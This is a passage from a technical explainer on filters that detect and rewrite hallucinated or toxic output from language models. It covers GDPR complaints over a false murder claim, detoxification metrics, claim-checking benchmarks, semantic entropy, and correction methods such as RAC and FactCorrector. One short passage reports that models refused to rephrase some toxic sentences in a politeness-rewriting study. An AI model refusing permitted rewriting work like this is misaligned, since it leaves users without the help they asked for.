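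The second complaint concerns a much worse error. In August 2024 Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never been charged with a crime, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The answer correctly gave his home town and number of sons. noyb (2025) asked Norway's regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model, meaning train it further, until its answers about Holmen are accurate. It also asked for temporary limits on the use of his data and suggested a fine.

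When noyb filed that complaint, ChatGPT already searched the web when asked about people and no longer told the murder story. noyb acknowledges this in *AI hallucinations* (2025) but argues that the false data may still be inside the model, and that the GDPR covers data a company processes internally as well as data it shows to users. OpenAI responded in the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* that the complaint concerned an older version and that online search had improved accuracy. noyb also told the BBC that Holmen's other searches that day could have influenced the answer.

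In a separate case, someone in the Netherlands asked OpenAI for all the personal data used to train its models. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) summarises OpenAI's account of the technical difficulty. OpenAI explained that its training data has no index of people. It can search for an exact identifier, such as an email address, but this would not find every passage about a person. OpenAI found no trace of the complainant's email address and promised to filter their verified details out of future training. The regulator treated the complaint as settled.

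There may also be no false record to find. Jansen (2026), in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, explains that a hallucination is a new statement generated by the model, not a copy of an error in the training data. On this view, ChatGPT's training data need never have said that Holmen killed anyone. Jansen therefore first asks whether a hallucinated statement about a real person legally counts as personal data. Jansen argues that this depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional, and ChatGPT's answer about Holmen read like a factual biography.

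noyb's argument is strongest when a block leaves only silence, because the person has then lost the true account along with the false one. It is weaker when the answers have become accurate and the remaining objection is to something inside the model that nobody can read as a record. Web search can't settle every case, however. It helps only if ChatGPT actually searches and finds reliable pages about the person.

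OpenAI now has a formal procedure for such requests. Its *Europe privacy policy* (2026) says that people can ask for a correction or removal, and that OpenAI will consider the request in light of the law and "the technical capabilities of our models". According to OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, applicants send links to the chats, reasons and proof of identity, and OpenAI weighs their privacy against free expression and the public interest. The company says it can't investigate disputed facts itself, so a person falsely accused of a crime has to supply the evidence. A successful request still removes the information from ChatGPT's responses, but reviewing each case should be less crude than banning a name.

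Neither noyb complaint has led to a decision. European rules let one national regulator take the lead on a company with its main EU establishment in that country, and Cross-Border Data Forum describes how these rules came to apply to OpenAI through its Irish subsidiary. noyb objected that the Dublin office mostly sells the product and the American company makes the decisions about the model, but both complaints went to Ireland. The first reached a complaint-handling unit there in January 2025, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, and noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* still listed it as pending in October 2026. The Irish regulator had become the lead authority on the Holmen complaint by June 2025, and noyb listed that case as pending in November 2026.

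### Giving the user a different answer

A filter can also replace a flagged answer, for example by sending the query to another model, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5. If the product doesn't tell the user about the switch, they may blame the stronger model for the weaker one's mistakes. Switching makes sense for dangers that grow with a model's abilities, such as help with weapons. It would have done little for Hood, because a less capable model can also invent a conviction.

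Another way is to keep the answer and repair it. *Aligner* (2024) describes an early corrector model, which takes a question and another model's answer and writes an improved answer. Each training example contains a question, an original answer and a correction. Paid annotators wrote about 27% of the corrections. They first wrote a harmless response, then used it and the original answer to write a correction that was also helpful. In one sample, a parent is angry that their daughter watched YouTube against orders, and the corrected answer opens by acknowledging that anger.

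The annotators aimed for harmlessness and helpfulness, which are different from faithfulness to the original. The difference matters a great deal when the answer is a summary, a translation or a quotation, but hardly at all when a chatbot gives its own advice, because the user wants good advice and doesn't care about the first draft.

A corrector that needs the whole answer can't help with streaming, so *Stream Aligner* (2025) corrects each sentence as it is written. After the main model writes a sentence, the corrector receives it along with the question and the text so far, then copies the sentence if it is good or rewrites it if not. Because the main model continues from the corrected text, an early repair can steer the rest of the answer away from harm, but a mistake by the corrector can also affect every later sentence.

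A model asked to rewrite harmful text may also refuse. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) asked two OpenAI models to rephrase 20 toxic sentences politely. GPT-4o rephrased 14 of them and GPT-4o mini 16. The sample is tiny, but it shows that a filter meant to preserve an answer can produce another refusal.

### Measuring what a softer sentence keeps

Text detoxification aims to make a toxic sentence polite without changing its meaning. Researchers have to measure both whether the output is polite and whether it keeps the meaning, because either goal is trivial by itself. The table shows some possible outputs for an invented complaint, "That idiot pharmacist gave my son double the dose."

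| Output | Insult removed? | Meaning kept? |
|---|---|---|
| That idiot pharmacist gave my son double the dose. | No | Yes |
| That pharmacist gave my son double the dose. | Yes | Yes, apart from the anger |
| I was unhappy with the pharmacist. | Yes | No, the overdose is missing |
| That pharmacist gave my son the correct dose. | Yes | No, the meaning is reversed |
| I can't help with that. | Yes | No |

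The usual tests score each output for removed toxicity (STA), similarity of meaning to the original (SIM) and fluency (FL). A joint score, J, multiplies the three for each sentence and averages the results:

J = average of (STA × SIM × FL)

An unchanged insult gets zero for toxicity removal, so its joint score is zero. A stock refusal removes all the toxicity but has almost no similarity to the original, so its joint score is also close to zero.

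*The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports results for Tatar, a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia. Tatoxa had the highest joint scores of all the systems compared, but they were only 69.5% and 68.0% on the two test sets. It scored 98.2% and 97.0% for toxicity removal, so most of the shortfall must come from similarity and fluency. Even an excellent rewrite loses points for differing somewhat from the original, so these scores don't mean that three sentences in ten changed their meaning.

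Most of the other models in the comparison also removed toxicity well but scored low on similarity and fluency. Tatoxa's developers concluded that these models change the text too much, probably because they handle Tatar poorly and Tatar slang even worse. Simply deleting the toxic words performed competitively. Deletion also works well on the pharmacist sentence, where the whole insult is one word. It fails when the toxic word is also the subject or the point of the sentence, as in Guardrails AI's "damn you!".

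A similarity score can miss a reversal of meaning. To build a set of training examples, *LLM in the Loop* keeps a rewritten sentence only if a language model outputs "yes" when prompted to check whether the meaning is preserved. The same model did the rewriting, so the check is not independent. The researchers also convert both sentences into vectors (lists of numbers) and calculate their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. They count a score above 0.70 as the same meaning. But "Hood reported the bribes" and "Hood took the bribes" share their subject and most of their words, and such pairs can score high even though only the second accuses Hood of a crime.

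*A Data-Centric Approach for Safe and Secure Large Language Models* (2025) reports that detoxification loses almost no meaning. In its test, a classifier judged whether paired sentences were paraphrases, and its accuracy differed by only 0.007 before and after both sentences were detoxified. This is weak evidence that meaning survived, because if the detoxifier removes the same fact from both sentences, they remain paraphrases. The test also appears to use a standard collection of paired news sentences, few of which would contain much for a detoxifier to change.

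Sometimes the instructions make it impossible to keep the meaning. *Text Detoxification* (2025) uses a prompt that requires a model to preserve the original viewpoint and emotional tone, but also to remove or neutralise insults, threats and "politically sensitive material". A model can't do both when the whole point of a sentence is a political accusation. If it follows the second instruction, it may turn criticism of the government into a polite sentence that no longer criticises anyone.

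### Words that somebody else said

Quotations and reports of abuse are especially easy to damage because the offensive words are often the information that matters. Suppose a tenant asks an assistant to tidy up a statement for a lawyer, and the statement includes "My landlord said he'd break my legs if I called the council." A softened version might read "My landlord asked me not to call the council." This is fluent and harmless, and it still mentions the landlord, the tenant and the call to the council, but it removes the tenant's evidence by turning a threat into a request.

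The same edit in an accurate news summary would introduce a false statement about a third person. If a politician used a slur in a speech and the filter replaces it with a neutral word inside the quotation marks, readers will believe the politician said something milder.

If a gay writer uses a reclaimed slur about himself and a filter changes it to "gay man", the new phrase refers to the same person but loses the defiance or affection that made him choose the word. A similarity score would probably rate this as a small change, though the writer might not see it that way. Errors in quotations, reports and reclaimed words would barely change an average over thousands of ordinary insults, so testers would have to score these categories separately to learn how often rewriting distorts them.

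## How do filters detect claims that nothing supports?

A support checker must determine which parts of an answer need checking and what to compare them with. Most checkers split the answer into atomic claims, retrieve passages about each claim, and judge whether the passages support it. Others use no sources and instead ask the model the same question several times and measure how much its answers disagree.

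### Checking one answer claim by claim

Suppose the town hall's assistant tells the resident, "You have 14 days to appeal, free of charge, at the Mill Street office. It closes on public holidays." The checker splits this into four claims and searches the parking rules for each one. It might reach these verdicts:

| Atomic claim | Passage retrieved | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Residents have 14 days to appeal a parking fine | "Appeals must reach us within 14 days of the notice." | Supported |
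| Appealing a parking fine is free | "An appeal costs £10, which we refund if you win." | Refuted |
| Residents can appeal at the Mill Street office | "Bring your appeal to the Mill Street office." | Supported |
| The Mill Street office closes on public holidays | Nothing about holidays | Unverifiable |

A rewriter could replace the refuted claim with the right wording from the rules, but the rules offer no replacement for the unverifiable claim. Many checkers return only "supported" or "unsupported", so their output doesn't distinguish these two cases.

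Errors can occur at every step, starting with splitting the text into claims. "It closes on public holidays" is unclear on its own, so the splitter has to replace "It" with "The Mill Street office". *TriQua* (2026), a method for evaluating factual accuracy, checks for missed replacements by having a language model read each claim alone and look for words that depend on context outside the claim. The claim fails if the original text explains those words, but passes if the original was just as vague, because then the splitter didn't cause the vagueness.

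A claim can also read well but omit context needed to check it. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a podcast about electric vehicles in which John Smith argues for government regulation. A splitter might reduce this to "John Smith supports government regulations." If Smith opposes regulation of AI or healthcare, a search could find those remarks instead, and the checker would mark an accurate sentence as false.

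Metropolitansky and Larson measured how often missing context changes the verdict. They took claims produced by four splitting methods, had a language model add any missing context, and ran separate web searches for the original and expanded versions. The verdicts differed for about one claim in eight, regardless of the splitting method.

Splitters can also invent or drop details, and a false detail that the splitter drops reaches the user unchecked. With Claimify, the researchers' own method, 99% of the claims followed from the original text, compared with 89% for another method, DnD. VeriScore matched Claimify on this measure but captured only 56% of the checkable details, compared with Claimify's 88%.

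Claimify skips a sentence if its context doesn't settle which of several readings is right. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) similarly lets its splitter reply "Cannot be decontextualized". Skipping avoids checking a claim the answer never made, but it leaves the sentence unchecked.

Retrieval can find the wrong passage. For example, one source sentence describes "Miller" as the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. If the splitter shortens this to "Miller has been described as an architect", the search may return a passage about a building designer called John Miller instead of Stephen Miller, Trump's adviser. The checker would then mark the claim as supported, using evidence about the wrong man.

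If the search finds nothing, the result depends on how the software defines support. A checker that looks only for contradictions will pass any invented claim that the source doesn't address. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used a tool that counts a claim as faithful unless it contradicts the source. Answers written from retrieved documents scored between 0.893 and 0.902, while answers written without documents scored 0.978 because there was nothing for them to contradict.

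The last step, judging, can fail on something as simple as a number. OpenAI's *Developing Hallucination Guardrails* (2024) includes a sample shop policy that gives full refunds for orders up to 30 days old and half refunds from 31 to 60 days. In a deliberately wrong reply, the assistant refuses a refund because the customer ordered within the last 60 days. The number 60 is in the policy, so a checker that only matches numbers would miss the error. Some filters instead translate such policies into formal logic.

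Comparing numbers can also cause false alarms. The checker in *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) has a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source. In the paper's main test, the rule caught 29 unsupported claims but rejected 107 supported ones.

### Small entailment models and large judges

The judging step is a form of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Developers can train a fairly small model to do this on pairs of sources and claims labelled with the right answer. MiniCheck, a family of such models from 2024, learned from artificial examples that GPT-4 helped create, and it roughly matched GPT-4 at checking claims. Some newer small checkers, such as *ThinknCheck* (2026), write out brief reasoning before they answer yes or no.

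*Developing a Reliable, Fast, General-Purpose Hallucination Detection and Mitigation Service* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes three small checkers built for Microsoft. The first looks for names, dates and other entities that are missing from the source. The second is an entailment model, and the third marks individual words that appear unsupported. In a small sample, new entities accounted for only about 5% of the errors that could be checked against the source, so an entity check alone would miss most of them. The word-marking model did about as well as GPT-4 on Microsoft's internal test and took 1.3 seconds per request, compared with 7.9 for GPT-4.

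A large general-purpose model can check a claim against a source without special training. The developer only has to give it the source, the claim and instructions, so it is easy to set up, but running it on every claim is expensive. In 2026 several companies released cheaper models called decision models, which choose from a fixed list of answers and give a probability without writing any text. Jev, the classifier that screened harmful prompts in an earlier example, is one of them.

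Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, gave the same 495 claims to Jev and to GPT-6 Astra, a leading OpenAI model. They scored both by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims that a checker passes and the share of unsupported claims that it flags. Random guessing would score 50%. The table also gives each checker's error rates over all 495 claims.

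| | Jev | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, averaged over 11 datasets | 73.3% | 73.8% |
| Unsupported claims passed (misses) | 23% | 14% |
| Supported claims flagged (false alarms) | 18% | 27% |
| Cost per 1,000 claims | $0.05 | $8.93 |

GPT-6 Astra and Jev have nearly the same balanced accuracy but make different mistakes. GPT-6 Astra suits an operator who mainly wants to stop unsupported claims. If the filter rewrites everything it flags, Jev would leave more good text alone. Letting GPT-6 Astra reason for longer raised its balanced accuracy by only 0.3 points.

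Both checkers were wrong on 66 of the claims, about three times as many as expected if their errors were unrelated. Some of those claims must be hard for any model, and a few may have the wrong human label.

### Asking the model again

When no source is available, a filter can compare a model's answers with one another. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes SelfCheckGPT as sampling several answers to the same question and measuring how much they disagree. The idea is that a model tends to repeat a fact it has learned well, while invented details change from one answer to the next.

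Comparing the wording alone would exaggerate the disagreement, because "14 days" and "two weeks" mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other. Semantic entropy (SE) measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

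SE = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of meaning c, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ sums over all meanings. In the simplest version, p(c) is the share of answers that have meaning c.

Suppose the town's assistant answers the question about the appeal deadline ten times. Six answers give 14 days, three give 28 days and one gives 21 days. The semantic entropy is then

SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

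It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten differed. *HalluScan* (2026) divides the result by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which is 0.39 here.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on questions about trivia, science and simple mathematics, using models from 2023. They report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Semantic entropy scored 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a version that ignored meaning.

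Grouping by meaning can still cause false alarms. Asked several times when a television service launched, a model sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The method put these answers in different groups and flagged a correct answer.

A more serious weakness is that semantic entropy misses errors the model repeats. If the town's assistant has learned an out-of-date deadline, it may give the same wrong answer ten times out of ten, which gives a semantic entropy of 0. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and aim to detect only what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) found similar problems with a related measure. The measure couldn't distinguish "I don't know" from a confident correct answer, and on questions about citations it tended to rate wrong answers as more reliable than correct ones.

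Semantic entropy is less effective at detecting unsupported claims in long answers, because a model builds on what it has already written. Once an answer has invented an appeals tribunal, for example, the tribunal's address and opening hours may follow with little variation. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured the semantic entropy of unsupported claims by four models from the Qwen3 family. It was 28% to 34% lower for claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first in a run. These later claims were also nearly four times as common as first claims, so the method was weaker on the more common kind of error.

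On average, checking repeated answers isn't much worse than using a small checker with a source. *RAGognizer* (2026) compares several methods on four sets of questions and answers. SelfCheckGPT, which checks repeated answers, has an average AUROC of 0.72, between the 0.75 of the largest MiniCheck model and the 0.68 of HHEM-2.1-Open, a small checker from Vectara. Results can vary widely between sets, and the MiniCheck model scores 0.83 on one and 0.63 on another. Repeated sampling also requires generating several extra answers to every question, so researchers have trained probes that estimate semantic entropy from the model's activations.

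### How hard the tests are

The main public test, LLM-AggreFact, combines 11 datasets of claims. Human labels record whether a source supports each claim, not whether the claim is true. *HalluGuard* (2025) lists the datasets' contents, which include summaries of dialogues, Wikipedia claims with their cited sources, search-engine answers, and answers to experts' questions in 32 fields.

In November 2026, Hobbs and Hinson reported a balanced accuracy of 79.5% for GauntletScore, a product of their company that combines the judgements of three models. This is the highest average so far, with a margin of error of about one point either way, but it is effectively tied with Nimble-v4-max, a decision model that also scores 79.5% after rounding. Averaged over the datasets, GauntletScore passes 82% of supported claims and misses 23% of unsupported ones.

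Scores vary greatly between datasets. The leading systems score around 90% on REVEAL, which tests steps of reasoning against Wikipedia passages, but only about 60% on ExpertQA, the set of experts' questions. In a set of news summaries, GauntletScore caught 33 of 57 unsupported claims, while one of its component models caught only 21 when it judged each summary as a whole. Many of the additional errors were found by checking long summaries one sentence at a time, which exposed single wrong details among many correct ones.

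But close reading can make a checker too strict. On the Wikipedia claims, GauntletScore passed only 71% of the supported ones, while the same component model passed 88% when used alone. In a sample of these errors, GauntletScore mostly rejected accurate paraphrases or claims that included a trivial detail missing from the source.

In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) also got mixed results from splitting. It raised the average balanced accuracy of a small MiniCheck model from 62.5% to 68.8%, but lowered that of a much larger one from 73.5% to 71.2%. OpenAI's guide recommends judging each sentence separately and then the whole answer, to keep context.

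RAGTruth, one of the datasets in LLM-AggreFact, consists of answers that models wrote from supplied texts and that people then checked for unsupported words. It is one of the easier datasets for current checkers, and Nimble-v4-max scores 90.5% on it. LLM-AggreFact supplies the source text for each claim, so none of its scores include the retrieval mistakes that a filter will also make when it has to find its own passages.

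Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) collected summaries by ten language models for *FaithBench* and made it harder by keeping the groups in which existing checkers disagreed most. Eleven people, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, labelled 660 summaries. They could mark a passage as unwanted, benign (absent from the source but true or reasonable), or questionable. At least two people labelled each summary independently, then discussed their disagreements. Before discussion, their agreement was sometimes no better than chance.

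The best checker in the original study had a balanced accuracy of only 58%. Tamber and colleagues later left out the benign and questionable cases, which makes the test easier, and OpenAI's o3-mini reached 69%. It reached 84% when they also showed it nine other summaries of the same article with human labels. A filter in a live product would rarely have such labelled examples for the document it is checking. These results are from early 2025, and newer models may do better.

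Human labels can be wrong. Wang and colleagues reviewed 20 cases in which GPT-4 and Microsoft's human annotators disagreed. The humans were wrong in 11, usually because they overlooked a hallucination, and GPT-4 was wrong in 9. The sample is small, but it suggests that some "false alarms" in a benchmark are real errors that the annotators missed.

### Why most flags can still be false alarms

Balanced accuracy gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight, even when unsupported ones are rare. In the RAGTruth portion of LLM-AggreFact, supported claims outnumber unsupported ones by about 12 to 1. GauntletScore flags 91% of the unsupported claims there and wrongly flags 15% of the supported ones. Because unsupported claims are so rare, about two in three of its flags are false alarms.

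A checker with a lower score can be more useful in this situation. On RAGTruth, the component model from the news example has a balanced accuracy about two points below GauntletScore's, but it wrongly flags only 7% of the supported claims. About half of its flags are correct. GauntletScore would catch more hallucinations, but it would also flag about twice as many supported claims, which might then be rewritten.

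AUROC has the same limitation because it measures only how well a checker ranks good and bad items. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.976 for Jev on a multi-turn version of RAGTruth. But the set contained only 12 positive cases, and Jev's F1 score was 0.52 when it flagged every item with a probability above 0.5.

The precision of Microsoft's word-marking model fell from 88% on a public set of summaries to 61% on the company's internal set. Wang and colleagues also ran their combined system on 630 summary points from a setting close to real use. It flagged 25, and a human reviewer agreed with 15 of those, a precision of 60%. On live traffic they measured precision above 80%, but with GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 had also labelled the system's training data, so this figure partly reflects how well the system had learned to imitate GPT-4.

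Operators therefore need to test a checker on their own traffic. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* warns that a threshold set on an equal mix of answerable and unanswerable questions won't transfer directly to real use. On Vectara's public test in October 2026, which Hobbs and Hinson cite, the newest models from four leading companies hallucinated in between 6.5% and 19.2% of their document summaries. The share of individual claims that are false is probably lower, since a summary with one hallucination usually also contains several correct claims.

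### What theory says about detection

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) ask whether a program could ever learn from examples to detect hallucinations. The program would judge whether a model hallucinates at all, not whether a particular claim is false.

They imagine a list of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements. The list may be infinite, but it must be countable, meaning one could number the worlds 1, 2, 3 and so on. The detector can look up whether a statement is true in any given world, but it isn't told which world is real. It receives true statements from the real world one at a time, and every true statement eventually appears. It can also check whether the language model would produce a particular statement.

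After each example, the detector guesses whether the model hallucinates, meaning that the model can produce at least one false statement. The detector succeeds if its guesses are all correct from some point on. It has unlimited computing power and its examples contain no errors. These conditions are generous, so a task that is impossible under them should be at least as hard in practice.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is possible exactly when the detector could identify the real world from the same examples. A program that has identified the real world can check the model's statements against it. To prove the converse, they turn a hallucination detector into a program that identifies the real world. True examples rule out any world that lacks one of them, but not a world that contains all the real truths and some falsehoods as well. The program therefore treats each remaining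 world as if it were a language model's output and discards any that the detector flags as hallucination.

The computer scientist Dana Angluin's 1980 work implies that it is usually impossible to identify which possible world is real from true examples alone. Suppose that every statement is true in one possible world, and that only a finite number are true in each of the others. A model that can produce every statement hallucinates in every world except the first. If the detector keeps seeing new true statements, it must eventually guess that the model doesn't hallucinate, since every statement may be true. If it then sees only repeats of those statements, it must eventually guess that the model does hallucinate, since they may be the only true ones. Alternating between new and repeated statements can therefore make the detector change its guess forever.

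The paper's own illustration contains a mistake, though the mistake doesn't affect the proof. In the illustration, the true statements are all the multiples of an unknown number. If the number is 2, a model that outputs multiples of 4 doesn't hallucinate, but one that outputs multiples of 3 does. A detector exists for this case, although Karbasi and colleagues say that none does. The greatest common divisor of the examples eventually equals the unknown number, which shows which statements are true.

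Adding false examples changes the result. If the detector eventually receives every possible statement with a correct label, true or false, it can succeed for any countable list of worlds. It raises an alarm when it receives a statement that is labeled false and that the model can produce. Any such statement will eventually appear, and if none exists, the detector correctly never raises an alarm.

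Karbasi and colleagues see this as support for training with expert feedback, and it fits the practice of including unsupported claims in a checker's training data. But the proof doesn't show how many false examples a detector needs, and it assumes that every label is correct. Real labels don't meet that condition, since FaithBench's annotators often disagreed. The impossibility result also doesn't rule out checking an answer against a grounding document. To find that an appeal costs £10, a checker needs to read the parking rules correctly, not learn every true statement about the world.

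## How are flagged claims rewritten?

The checker flags the claim to change, but the rewriter has to word the correction. The rewriter usually receives the original answer, the flagged claims and the passages that contradict them. Sometimes the source doesn't contain a replacement, as with the town assistant's claim that the Mill Street office closes on public holidays. The rewriter must then either keep or delete the claim, and correction methods differ in which they choose.

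### Search, compare and edit

Two methods from 2023 shaped later work. The first, RARR, by Gao and colleagues, corrects a finished answer. A language model writes questions about the answer, a search engine finds evidence for each question, and the model edits the answer where it conflicts with the evidence, changing as little as possible. Gao and colleagues scored both how well the evidence supported the new text and how much of the original survived. Without the second score, a system could do well by replacing the answer with a search result.

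The second method, Chain-of-Verification, came from researchers at Meta and needs no search engine. The model drafts an answer, writes questions that test the draft's facts, answers them without rereading the draft, and then revises the draft. Rereading the draft while answering would make the model more likely to repeat its mistakes. But the method can't fix an error that the model also makes when answering the questions.

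RARR makes its edits one after another, so later edits build on any early mistake. It also runs a separate search for every question, which is slow. To avoid both problems, *RAC* (Li and Flanigan, 2025) searches once and corrects each atomic claim once. It uses the user's question as the search query and splits the answer into claims. A language model compares each claim with the retrieved text, corrects it if necessary, and then revises the whole answer to match the corrected claims. In one example, RAC changes the birth date and the year of the first role in a biography of the South Korean actor Kang Ji-hwan, and leaves the surrounding sentences the same.

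If the original model had documents when it wrote the answer, RAC adds a check before the correction step. The check labels each claim true, false or not mentioned, and RAC corrects only the false ones. It keeps claims that the documents don't mention, because removing them gave worse results in early experiments. RAC would therefore leave the claim about public holidays in the answer.

Li and Flanigan found that this extra check helps only when most of the answer is already right. It lowered scores for answers written without documents because it blocked some necessary corrections. When answers were written with documents, the corrector added errors to correct claims without the check.

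The table shows results for biographies written by GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. Each score is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports, as judged by another language model. The last column gives total time relative to writing an answer with documents and not correcting it. CRITIC and EVER are two other correction methods. CRITIC searches and revises in several rounds, and EVER corrects the answer one sentence at a time.

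| Method | Written without documents | Written with documents | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.9% | 93.4% | 1× |
| RARR | 79.6% | 85.5% | 70× |
| CRITIC | 85.2% | 92.0% | 8.1× |
| EVER | 93.3% | 93.7% | 98× |
| RAC | 88.2% | 93.7% | 3.9× |

RARR lowered the score of the better answers by about eight points. Li and Flanigan ran this test, and RARR competes with their own method, RAC, so RARR's developers might have got better results from it. RAC raised the score of those answers by only 0.3 points, within the margin of error. It helped most where the original answers were poor. It raised the score of Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model, from 48.7% to 79.8% without documents, but raised GPT-4o's score with documents only from 92.7% to 92.9%.

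One of the two researchers also reviewed 100 corrected answers from GPT-4o to see where the process failed. Ninety had no fault, in four the search had returned incorrect content, and one contained an error that RAC had added. This is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a single reviewer and a strong model that already had documents to work from.

### Combining the evidence in a graph

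RAC judges each claim by itself, whereas *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) combines the evidence about all the claims before changing any of them. It splits the answer into self-contained claims, runs a web search for each one, and builds a graph in which every claim and every retrieved passage is a point. A language model estimates whether each passage supports or contradicts each claim, and how likely that relation is. The graph can also link passages that support or contradict one another.

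FactCorrector starts each claim at a 0.5 probability of being true and each passage from a reliable source at 0.99. Supporting passages raise a claim's probability and contradicting ones lower it. FactCorrector then labels the claim true if its final probability is above 0.5, false if it is below, and unverified if it stays at exactly 0.5, usually because no passage is relevant to it.

FactCorrector's rewriter receives the false claims, along with all the passages linked to them, and corrects the claims. It also receives the unverified claims and removes them. It would therefore delete the claim about public holidays that RAC would keep.

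After each rewrite, the system calculates the answer's factual precision:

factual precision = supported claims ÷ all claims

FactCorrector keeps the new version of an answer only if its precision, the share of its claims that evidence supports, is higher than the old version's. It repeats the process until precision reaches a chosen level or stops improving. Deleting an unsupported claim raises precision, as correcting it does. If evidence supports 8 of an answer's 10 claims, deleting the other two raises precision from 80% to 100%, even if both were true.

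To test FactCorrector, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues built VELI5, a set of 17,522 questions and answers based on a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Half of the answers are the forum's most popular replies, some of which contain mistakes. A language model wrote the other half with deliberate errors. FactCorrector itself produced the reference correction for each answer.

The main experiment used 200 of these answers and four language models. FactCorrector raised average factual precision from 71% to 92%. RAC reached 88%, but so did a simple prompt that told the model to correct the answer from its own knowledge. The researchers suggest that the models may have seen the Reddit threads in training, which would make VELI5 unusually easy for the simple prompt.

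FactCorrector's lead mostly disappears on other data. On 183 biographies, its average gain was practically the same as the gain from RAC or from adding search results for the question to the prompt. On 200 answers about history, precision was already about 89% or higher, and FactCorrector made almost no difference.

The graph also requires many model calls. The number of calls grows with the number of claims times the number of passages, so 20 claims and 50 passages could require 1,000 calls. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model on VELI5 to correct an answer in one call. With all four models, it improved precision less than the full system did. Since it learned from FactCorrector's corrections, it may also have learned FactCorrector's mistakes.

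### Correcting without a source

Some filters have no documents to search. *HalluClean* (Zhao and Zhang, 2026), for example, relies on the language model's own reasoning. The model plans how to check the text, follows the plan step by step, and decides whether the text contains a hallucination. If it does, the model rewrites the text using its reasoning as a guide.

In the paper's example, one text says that the pilot Gordon Gollob's career ended after a flying accident in 1944, and another says it ended after a car accident in 1943. HalluClean generates a plan to compare the person, event and date, finds the contradiction, and changes the second text to match the first. Nothing in this procedure establishes that the first text was right, so the change may replace a true account with a false one.

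Zhao and Zhang report two scores for the rewrites. The first is the share of hallucinations removed, according to another model, GPT-4o-mini. The second is the share of rewrites close in meaning to a reference answer, according to an automatic similarity score. The table shows both for the version that runs on GPT-3.5-Turbo. The last column is an estimate based on their reported accuracy and F1 scores for detection, assuming that half of the test items had no hallucinations.

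| Task | Hallucinations judged gone | Rewrites close to the reference | Good items flagged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 72.5% | 25.5% | 38% |
| Dialogue | 89.0% | 83.0% | 50% |
| Summaries | 59.5% | 59.0% | 21% |

The first column mostly measures detection rather than rewriting. Its values are nearly identical to the share of hallucinations that HalluClean detected, as calculated from the same detection scores, so GPT-4o-mini must have approved almost every rewrite. But for questions, only about a third of the approved rewrites were close to the reference answer. Some of the rest may have been correct but worded differently, while others may have replaced a wrong answer with another wrong answer or with something too vague to be wrong.

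The similarity score can also be too high. In the dialogue task, many hallucinations are one wrong name in an otherwise correct sentence. Such a sentence already resembles the reference, so it could pass with the wrong name still in it.

HalluClean would send half of all good dialogue responses to the rewriter, according to the estimates in the last column. Zhao and Zhang score revisions only for items that contained a hallucination, so their results don't show how many of these good responses were still good after rewriting.

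### Microsoft's correction feature

Microsoft released a preview of its correction feature in September 2024. A developer has to turn the feature on and supply grounding documents. When the checker flags a sentence, the system sends a new request to a language model, which compares the sentence with the documents. According to katelynrothney, the model may delete the sentence if it is unrelated to the documents, and rewrites it to agree with them if part of it is related. Either way, the user sees only the corrected text.

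This rule works well for a sentence that conflicts with the source on one point. In one of Microsoft's examples, a medical summary names a patient as Kevin, the source says Jane, and the feature changes the name. The claim about public holidays is harder to correct. The parking rules mention the Mill Street office, so the sentence is partly related to the source, but they don't give the office's holiday hours. The model has to rewrite the sentence from a document that doesn't contain the answer.

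The checker can also describe a contradiction as a gap in the source. Microsoft's *快速入门:有据性检测(预览版)*, the Chinese edition of its quick-start guide, includes an answer that gives someone's pay as $12 an hour when the source text gives $10. The checker correctly flags the answer, but explains that the source doesn't mention 12 and is therefore "neutral". A person who relied on this explanation might delete the figure instead of correcting it to $10.

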